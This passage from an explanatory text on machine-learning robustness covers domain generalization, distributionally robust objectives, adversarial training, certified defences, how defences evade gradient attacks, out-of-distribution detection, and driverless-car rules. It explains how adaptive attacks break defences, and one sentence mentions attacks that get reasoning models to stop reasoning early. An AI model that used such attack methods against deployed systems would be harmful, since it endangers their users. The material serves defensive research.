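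*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that pooling all the data is suboptimal when the right answer to the same input differs between domains, and that training with information about the domain can do better. For example, a model that takes orders for a "coke" benefits from data on the customer's region, because in some regions the word means any soft drink.

The larger change since 2020 is in the model that training starts from. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a CLIP model on five of the DomainBed datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 65.5%, worse than the 71.5% the CLIP model scored without fine-tuning. CLIPood, a method that keeps the model close to its starting point, scored 78.1%. Ordinary training therefore no longer matches the best methods when fine-tuning can destroy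 much of what the starting model has learned.

Teterwak and colleagues then split the test images by how well the CLIP model had matched each image with its correct label before fine-tuning.

| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best method | Training that included the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched beforehand | 71.1% | 84.7% | 91.0% |
| Poorly matched beforehand | 47.0% | 57.2% | 75.8% |

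They conclude that current methods mainly use what the model learnt from the web. That reasonably explains the low scores in the bottom row, but the best method still gained ten points there, six of them from averaging the model's weights over the course of training. The hardest images came from wildlife cameras, where the best method reached 24.9% on the poorly matched images and training that included the test domain reached 83.2%.

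Two benchmarks from 2026 mostly repeat the 2020 result. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found no alternative objective that significantly beat ERM overall, and several that were significantly worse in one of its two settings. For *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), Dong, Li and colleagues trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine video, sound or other signals, and they describe the gains over ERM as marginal. On sentiment analysis, the best method gained one point. The gain was more than marginal on finding faults in motors, where accuracy rose from 69.9% to 78.2%, although a model trained on the target conditions reached 99.9%. The method that did best on kitchen videos with sound came last on motors, below ERM, so a developer can't pick a method from its results on another task.

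### When does a robust objective pay?

DRO can also define U by distance, as every distribution within a radius r of the training data. The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the cases of one distribution to turn it into the other. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, proved a bound for this version that holds for a finite number of training examples:

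excess loss under Q ≤ L · (distance from Q to the nearest distribution in U) + penalty(r) + other terms

The excess loss is how much worse the model does than the best possible model for Q, and L is the most the loss can change when a case moves by one unit. A larger radius r reduces the first term, which reaches zero once U contains Q, but it also raises the penalty, because training then covers shifts that never happen. The other terms do not depend on r, and the part due to the limited sample shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For ERM the radius is zero, so the first term includes the whole distance and there is no penalty.

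Li and colleagues' own example shows that a better bound does not always mean a better model. The model chooses a number x between 0 and 1, and its loss is |1 − xz|, where z is 1 in all the training cases. ERM chooses x = 1, as does DRO with any radius below 1. A rival method, robust satisficing, accepts a set amount of extra training loss to reduce how fast the loss can grow as conditions change. With an allowance of 0.2, it chooses x = 0.8. Compared with x = 1, this lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.2 if z is 1.5 in use, but raises it from 0 to 0.2 if z stays at 1, and from 0.5 to 0.6 if z falls to 0.5.

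Both methods therefore help only if the developer knows something about the shift. In theory, DRO is the better choice when the size of the shift is known but not its direction, and robust satisficing is better when the direction is known but the size is badly underestimated. In a simulation of ten shops facing higher demand, both generally cost less than ERM as long as the assumed rise was smaller than the real one. When the assumed rise was too large and stock was cheap, DRO ordered so much that it did substantially worse than ERM. These were inventory problems with only a few numbers per case, and nobody knows the right radius for an image model whose camera will be used in snow.

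### Adversarial training

An attacker's options are easier to write down than the weather, at least when the threat model allows only small changes to each pixel. Madry and others (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to train directly on the worst of those changes:

min over θ  E[ max over δ in Δ(x) of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem and the outer part is the developer's. Each training step deals with them in turn. For every image in a small batch, the algorithm starts from a random change δ within the limit ε. It then takes a small step of the fast gradient sign method, moving every pixel by α, and cuts back any change larger than ε:

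δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y)), −ε, ε )

The algorithm repeats this step several times, a procedure called projected gradient descent (PGD). It then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their correct labels. Because this changes the network slightly, the algorithm has to compute new attacks for the next batch. The weight adjustment would be a correct step on the objective above if PGD found the exact worst change. PGD finds only an approximation, so the training gives no guarantee against a better attack.

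Each attack step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training with ten attack steps per batch takes about 11 times as long. Using a single attack step avoids most of the extra time, but the network sometimes learns to resist that attack in a way that leaves it open to stronger ones. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared the two approaches on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, with four limits on how much an attack could change a picture. At the smallest limit, robust accuracy was 22.7% with a single-step method and 23.8% with ten steps. At the largest, it was 0% with the single-step method and 4.1% with ten steps.

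### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Networks trained this way get more ordinary images wrong. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports that a small network trained with a well-known version of the method correctly classified 81.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 50.1% of attacked ones. Ordinary networks exceed 95% on the unaltered images, but those networks are usually larger. *VanillaBench* (2026) warns that comparing published scores this way mixes the effect of the training with differences between architectures.

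Tsipras and others (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that for certain data, making a model robust unavoidably loses some accuracy, however many examples there are. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, a faint brightness pattern was almost always right but easy for an attacker to reverse. We can add a visible clue, the shape of the ears, which is right 95% of the time and can't be altered by the attacker.

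In 5% of ordinary pictures, the ears point to the wrong animal and the pattern to the right one. A model with 99% ordinary accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of these, so it must usually follow the pattern when the two conflict. Under attack, the other 95% of pictures show the same conflict, but now the ears are right. The model still follows the ears in at most a fifth of them, which limits its accuracy under attack to 19%. A model that uses only the ears has a lower ordinary accuracy, 95%, but keeps it under attack.

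The argument holds only if an attacker can make one class look like another in everything except an imperfect clue. *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (Yang and others, 2020) argues that images of different classes in standard datasets are too far apart for that, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust should exist. It attributes the loss of accuracy to training methods that fail to find such a classifier. The best results partly support this view, because the loss of ordinary accuracy has become much smaller than in the small network above.

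### The best results, and whether scale helps

*RobustBench* is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. In its main threat model for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, an attacker who knows the whole network can change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps, which people barely notice. In an older copy of the table, which the security researcher Nicholas Carlini used in a data-extraction exercise, the top network has 71.07% robust accuracy and 93.27% ordinary accuracy. A larger network by Bartoldson and others held first place by June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), so the best score is somewhat above 71%. Even the best of these defences fails on more than a quarter of the pictures under attack.

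Robustness improves with network size, but slowly. *Auto-ART* (2026) reproduces leaderboard entries in which one training method reached 63.4% with a standard network and 66.1% with one about seven times as large. Extra data also matter. The top two entries in Carlini's copy of the leaderboard each used 50 million additional synthetic images, a thousand times as many as the original training set. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and others, 2024) predicts from its own measurements that robustness will keep rising with scale but level off short of perfect. Part of the remaining error comes from attacked pictures that people can't classify correctly either.

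More computing at run time has made some systems more robust. It did little for KataGo, which still lost most games to the ring attack even with very long searches. But *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba and others, 2025) found that many attacks on OpenAI's reasoning models succeeded less often when the models could reason for longer, even without adversarial training. Longer reasoning did not help against every attack, and some attacks worked by getting the model to stop reasoning early.

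### A guarantee by adding noise

Adversarial training leaves open the possibility that a better attack exists, whereas a certified defence proves that no attack within stated limits will succeed. Randomised smoothing can provide this proof for almost any classifier. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the method a rigorous basis in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

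Suppose a share p of all possible noisy copies gets that answer, and p is more than half. An attacker who changes the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The share can fall furthest if the boundary between the answers is flat and lies straight ahead, and in that case it falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

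R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

No attack smaller than R can change the answer, whatever the attacker knows. Ford and colleagues' estimate of an ordinary network's distance to the nearest error had the same form, but for the smoothed network R is a proven minimum.

With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.25, and the classifier giving the same answer on p = 99% of noisy copies, the guaranteed radius R is 0.58. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of 1.74, three times that radius. The guarantee covers changes of up to about 2.7/255 to every number. More noise would extend it, but would also hide the object and lower the classifier's accuracy on noisy copies.

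The method is also slow. The system can't classify every possible noisy copy, so it estimates p from a sample, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and R is 0.62. With 100,000 copies, R rises to 0.95, but a car can't run its detector 100,000 times for each camera frame.

The certificate guarantees that the model's answer will not change, even if that answer is wrong. It covers only changes with a small total size. A sticker that alters 100 numbers by 0.5 each makes a change with a total size of 5, and snow or a new camera angle makes a far larger one.

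### Why published defences kept failing

Many defences without a proof of robustness looked strong in their own papers but failed soon afterwards. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found a common reason. The defences disrupted the calculation that attacks use to find images the model misclassifies, but the model still misclassified those images.

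A developer could make a network appear robust to PGD by multiplying all of its scores by 1,000. The network would give the same answers as before, so it would be just as easy to fool. But a gap of 1 between two scores would become a gap of 1,000, so the confidence would round to 100% and the computed slope of the loss would round to zero. PGD follows that slope to find attacks, so it would fail. An attacker who knows about the multiplication can divide the scores by 1,000 or use the difference between them directly.

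Attackers can adapt to other defences in other ways. If a defence rounds the pixel values, the attacker can ignore the rounding when calculating slopes. If it adds randomness, the attacker can average over many random draws, and if it includes a detector for attacks, the attacker can search for an image that fools the detector as well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer and others (2020) broke a series of defences whose developers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. Those developers had often made small changes to a standard attack instead of working out where their own defence was weakest.

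AutoAttack catches the simpler failures because one of its attacks is unaffected by multiplying the scores and another doesn't use slopes. *RobustBench* reports that AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than earlier papers had claimed in almost every case. But AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so a developer can produce a defence that resists only those. The RobustBench leaderboard's maintainers therefore invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

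A sound evaluation states the threat model and assumes that the attacker knows the defence. It combines attacks that use the model's gradients with attacks that don't, and gives them more steps and new starting points until their success rate stops rising. The results are suspect if an attacker with full knowledge does worse than one who can see only the model's answers, or if accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit. *Auto-ART* automates one check for disrupted gradients, which found 11 of 12 known cases, but with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

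Thorough testing takes a lot of computing, so researchers take shortcuts. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used only a quarter of the test images, and its scores were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. Average accuracy can also hide poor results on the weakest class. *FragileFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports accuracy on the worst class under attack, and counts answers that are still correct but close to changing.

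### How far protection carries over

A network trained to resist one kind of small pixel change can still fail against another. *RobustBench* has a second threat model for CIFAR-10 that limits the total size of the change to 0.5. An attacker can change a single number by that full amount, which is about 16 times the first threat model's limit of 8/255. Under the first threat model, the attacker can instead change every number by 8/255, for a total of 1.74. Each threat model allows changes that the other forbids, so training against one leaves out much of what the other allows. Across ten networks, *Auto-ART* found that robustness was on average 23.5 percentage points lower under the worst of several such limits than under a single one.

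Developers can train a network against several kinds of change at once by generating an attack of each kind at every training step and training on the one that causes the largest error. Each added kind requires more computation, and the network may become less robust to each one than a network trained against that kind alone. Developers also still have to include every kind of attack they want the network to resist. Adversarial training does nothing, for instance, about poisoning, which *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes as an attacker inserting false examples into the training data.

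Earlier comparisons of attack-resistant networks found that protection against pixel changes carries over to random noise. It carries over much less to new places and cameras, and it can make models rely more on backgrounds. Methods for natural shift have similar limits. Dong and colleagues tested models trained to handle new domains by corrupting or removing one of their signals. All the methods lost a lot of accuracy, and some that had raised accuracy on new domains had also made the model's confidence a less reliable sign of whether it was right.

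## Can a system recognise conditions it was not prepared for, and stay out of them?

No training method prepares a model for everything, so developers also try to make systems notice unfamiliar conditions and then slow down, refuse or ask for help. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection scores each input for how unfamiliar it looks and flags those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the unfamiliar inputs but also flags more of the familiar ones.

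### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose one in 10,000 frames from a car's camera is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those frames but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million frames, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and flags 9,999 familiar ones, so only about one alarm in 106 is real. At ten frames a second, the car gets a false alarm every ten seconds on average. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 familiar frames, with the detector still catching 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

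The car could wait for several alarms in a row before responding, but false alarms tend to come in runs because an odd-looking stretch of road stays in view for many frames. If false alarms were independent, only one frame in a million would start a run of three.

False alarms do little harm if the car only slows slightly, but some responses are dangerous. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes an October 2021 crash of a Pony.ai test car. A diagnostic check may have misread a harmless rounding difference as an error in the car's location. The driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. A false alarm from an OOD detector could do the same harm if it also shut down the driving system, although the check in this crash was not an OOD detector.

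### Confidence, distance and disagreement

The simplest score is the model's own confidence, with low confidence counting as unfamiliar. Many networks are highly confident on unfamiliar inputs, for reasons covered earlier, and softmax also discards information that might help. Scores of 10 and 5 for two possible answers give a confidence of 99.3%, and so do scores of 2 and −3. The energy score keeps the overall level:

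energy(x) = −ln Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

Here f_k(x) is the score for answer k. The energy is about −10 in the first case and −2 in the second, and a higher energy counts as less familiar. This measure helps if familiar inputs usually produce larger scores, but it can fail far from the training data, where a ReLU network's scores can grow without limit.

Distance methods use the network's internal features, the list of numbers it computes just before its final scores. The detector stores these lists for the training examples and measures how far a new input's list is from the nearest stored ones. It can only detect differences that the features record. For example, the network that told stars from moons by their location might give a square at the top right almost the same features as a star, so the detector would not flag the square.

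A third approach is to train several models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. If two models disagreed as often as pairs of D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks did, an alarm at every disagreement would catch about half of the pictures of familiar objects in unfamiliar settings and flag 16% of ordinary ones. Larger groups of models should do better, but each added model requires more computing. Models that learnt the same shortcut may also agree on a wrong answer.

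### How well do current detectors work?

The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes the usual test of whether a model can recognise unfamiliar images. Researchers choose one dataset as familiar and others as unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD). The unfamiliar images are near-OOD if they resemble the familiar ones but belong to new classes, and far-OOD if their content is very different, such as handwritten digits for a model trained on photographs.

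The main measures are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is another name for the AUC used for deepfake detectors, here with unfamiliar images in place of fakes. For FPR95, researchers set the threshold so that the detector is right about 95% of one kind of image, and report the share of the other kind that it gets wrong. (Papers differ on which kind they fix at 95%.)

*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) gives results for a recent method that uses CLIP to compare images with written descriptions.

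| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Type | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO (objects from other classes) | Near | 84.2% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet | Textures | Far | 96.7% | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Near | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST digits | Far | 99.97% | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Near | 91.8% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST digits | Far | 100% | 0% |

The method separates digits from photographs almost perfectly, but its error rate on the first row is 61%. This means either that it flags 61% of familiar images to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones, or that it misses 61% of unfamiliar images while flagging 5% of familiar ones. Both are far worse than the 95% and 1% in the camera-frame example. Near-OOD is the more relevant test for a car, because a closed lane looks much like an open one.

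No kind of score works best in every case. *RankOOD* (2025) compared 34 methods, and its own came second on near-OOD images and third on far-OOD ones. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that several existing methods are strongly biased towards particular datasets. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that does well on a benchmark will also do well on images from a new camera.

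These benchmarks also take their unfamiliar images from new classes, for which the model has no right answer. They don't test cases like snow on a familiar street, where a right answer exists and the model may still give it. The model can get unfamiliar inputs right and familiar inputs wrong. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which compares 21 detection methods on 56 image networks, therefore measures separately how well each method distinguishes unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the network classifies correctly, and from familiar ones that it misclassifies.

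An attacker can target the detector as well as the model. According to *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024), inputs altered to fool a classifier are hard for out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors to recognise as outliers, and researchers neglected how well the leading detectors resist attack in earlier experiments. An attacker can also trigger alarms on purpose. In 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

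### What a detector cannot learn from familiar data

A detector of unfamiliar inputs is normally trained only on familiar ones. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang and others, 2022) showed that this can make the task unlearnable. A task is learnable if, with enough training examples, some algorithm gets close to the best possible detector under every distribution that the theory allows. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) extended the theory to the measures that researchers commonly use.

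Both papers give a condition that any learnable problem must meet. The 2022 version requires, roughly, that a single detector can be the best one for familiar inputs and also the best one for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a measurement lies anywhere from 0 to 1 for familiar inputs and from 0.8 to 1.8 for unfamiliar ones. Between 0.8 and 1, the detector should accept an input if unfamiliar inputs are rare and flag it if they are in the majority. An algorithm cannot learn from the training data how common unfamiliar inputs are or where they begin, so no algorithm can choose correctly in every case. If unfamiliar inputs started at 1.2, flagging everything above 1 would be best however common they were.

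Fang and colleagues note that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) turns several of the negative results into positive ones by loosening the definition of learnable. The looser definition lets the number of examples needed depend on the problem, rather than requiring one number to be enough for every problem.

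For example, a detector might flag any input that is further than a distance r from every training example. If the closest unfamiliar input is a distance g from the familiar ones, r has to be smaller than g, and the training data have to be dense enough that nearly every familiar input has a neighbour within r. This is possible for any particular g with enough data, but no fixed amount is enough for every g, so a developer who doesn't know g can't tell whether the data are sufficient.

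### Calibration and the option to refuse

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Developers can improve calibration with temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a number T before softmax. With two possible answers, T = 2 reduces a confidence of 99.3% to 92.4%. Developers choose T using held-out familiar data, so temperature scaling corrects confidence only for data of that kind.

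In the two-clue example, the predictor was well calibrated in training. In deployment, when the clues agreed, it was 98.7% confident but right only 17% of the time. No choice of T would fix this, because with two possible answers, the predictor's confidence in the one it chooses can't fall below 50%.

Ovadia and others (2019) compared many methods in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* and found that confidence became less reliable as the data shifted further from the training data. Good calibration on familiar data usually did not carry over to shifted data. Averaging the answers of several separately trained networks performed best overall, but it also got worse as the shift grew.

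Calibration matters for selective prediction, in which a model may refuse to answer. Let g(x) be 1 when the model answers and 0 when it refuses. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those cases:

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x) ] / E[g(x)]

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal carries a penalty of c, the model should answer only when its probability of being right is above 1 − c. When the penalty for a refusal is a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, that cutoff is 90%. This rule minimises the expected penalty if the model's confidence is calibrated; otherwise, the model may answer many cases that it should refuse.

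Pedestrian detector A, which is right in 95% of daytime scenes and 60% of night scenes, could be made to refuse whenever it recognises night. If half of all driving were at night and it always recognised night, its coverage would be 50% and its accuracy would rise from 77.5% without refusals to 95%. If it failed to recognise a fifth of night scenes, its coverage would be 60% and its accuracy 89.2%. Testing that imperfect detector on the mostly daytime test set would have overstated both figures, giving a coverage of 92% and an accuracy of 94.2%.

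When a bank's AI system declines to decide a case, the bank can pass it to a member of staff. A car travelling at 60 mph can't wait for a decision, so it needs a safe way to carry on or stop.

### Testing a new distribution before using the model

A distribution can shift without any single input looking unfamiliar. Every combination of the two clues in deployment also occurs in training, so an OOD detector would have no unfamiliar input to flag. But the clues conflict in 23% of training cases and 77% of deployment cases. In 20 unlabelled deployment cases, a developer would expect about 15 conflicts instead of 5, and would probably notice the difference.

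Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, developed a theory of such tests. The algorithm receives labelled training examples and unlabelled examples from the new conditions, then accepts or rejects those conditions. If it accepts, the classifier it returns must have a low error there. It must also accept, with high probability, whenever the inputs have the same distribution as in training, so it can't meet the low-error requirement by rejecting everything.

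Suppose a camera stops working once fog passes some density, on a scale from 0 to 100, but nobody knows the limit. In the training data, the camera always worked at 48 or below and never at 52 or above. Every limit that fits these data lies between 48 and 52, so they all give the same predictions outside that range. The test measures what share of new readings fall inside it. If 1% do, any limit that fits the training data is wrong in at most about 1% of the new cases, even if thick fog is much more common than before. If 30% do, the test rejects.

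Earlier theory, such as the work of Ben-David and colleagues, mostly bounded the error using a distance between the training distribution and the new one. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024) points out that this approach gives no guarantee for algorithms that run in realistic time without strong assumptions about the new distribution. Efficient tests now exist for halfspaces, which are classifiers with a single flat boundary, and *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) extends them to other classes of classifier. All of these classifiers are still much simpler than the networks that process camera images.

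The guarantee also depends on how the right answers in the two distributions are related. After the overnight swap of "cat" and "dog", for instance, the test would have to accept a model that was now always wrong. Because the test needs a sample from the new conditions, it is better suited to a hospital that can collect a month of unlabelled scans before using a model than to a car driving in snow for the first time.

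### Setting and monitoring the limits of operation

Developers can also restrict where and when a system operates. For a driving system, these limits are called the operational design domain (ODD), and any safety claim about the system applies only inside them. But *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* warns that a model may also fail inside the ODD, and illustrates this with a traffic-sign detector for European roads. Keeping the car in Europe avoids Chinese signs, which are outside the ODD. The detector may still fail on a rare European sign if there are too few training images for it to learn the sign. It may also fail to learn a sign that the data cover well, because of how developers trained the detector.

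The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers to declare an operational design domain (ODD) before they deploy driverless cars, and to certify that they have designed the cars to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. Manufacturers must also list the common conditions the cars can't handle reliably, such as snow, fog or construction zones, and explain how the cars identify bad weather that requires them to stop. They need approval for an amended application before they add a new area or type of road, remove a listed restriction, or raise the top speed by more than 15 mph.

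Most companies must also test for at least 50,000 miles throughout the intended domain. A scene that occurs once in a million miles has about a 5% chance of appearing in that distance, so the required mileage alone is weak evidence of how a system handles rare scenes.

Some limits are easy to monitor. A car can check its location and road type against a map, and the time against a clock. But to detect fog or a closed lane, it relies on its sensors and perception, which may fail in those same conditions. If the car doesn't recognise that it has left the conditions it was designed for, it drives on as usual and starts none of its planned responses. Tesla's late or missing visibility warnings and Waymo's drives into closed lanes are examples of this weakness.

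Even a system that recognises unfamiliar conditions well will miss some of them across a large fleet. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week and meets a closed lane once every 10,000 miles, or 200 times a week. If it recognises 99% of those closed lanes, it will still miss about two a week.

A system may also reach its limits without warning. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) notes that police or road officials may send a driverless truck on a detour outside its operational design domain (ODD), so obeying them can conflict with staying inside the approved limits.

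### Stopping safely

When a car recognises that it can't continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stop in a safe place. California's rules let companies choose among several responses, including handing control to a driver, moving out of active traffic lanes, and continuing to a safe stopping place.

Stopping can also cause harm. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road because the traffic signals had gone out. California now makes companies report each time a driverless car stops in an active lane and someone has to drive it away or retrieve it.

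Even moving to a safer place relies on perception. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, then part of General Motors. The Cruise car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise later said in its recall report that the car was trying to pull over out of traffic, which would have been sensible after many other collisions.

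### Rules and standards

The main international standard for failures of this kind is ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design can't handle the situation, as when low sun blinds a working camera. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a software error. ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, then improve the system or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable.

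Nobody can list undiscovered scenarios, but a statistical method called Good–Turing estimation can suggest how often a car will meet one. The estimated rate of new kinds of scenario per mile is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, divided by the miles driven. In the earlier example with 10,000 kinds of rare scene, each occurring once per million miles, about 3,700 would appear exactly once in a million miles of data. That gives an estimate of one new kind every 270 miles, which matches the true rate in that example. The estimate applies only to more driving of the same sort, so a company that moves from city streets to freeways has to start counting again.

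California can now narrow a driverless-car company's operational design domain (ODD) after the company has begun operating. Until April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. The new rules, which the DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), let it restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operation in bad weather. The DMV can impose a restriction immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, and must lift the restriction once the company provides data that satisfy the DMV that the problem is fixed.

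The November 2026 ban on Waymo's driverless cars on California freeways is a restriction of this type. It excludes many freeway trips the cars would have completed safely, but the cars can comply by checking a map, without recognising a construction zone. Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. This gives the cars information their sensors may have missed.

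Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). Developers may provide robustness through backup or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data.

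Article 15 sets no minimum score. It requires a system's instructions to state its accuracy, but doesn't specify which conditions the test must cover. Detector A's developers could therefore report 91.5% from their mostly daytime test, although its accuracy in use was 77.5%. The article also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could make such figures more informative.

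These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). As the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and access to essential services. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products covered by the safety laws in section A of the Act's first annex. Motor vehicles come under section B of that annex, so Article 15 does not apply directly to self-driving cars.
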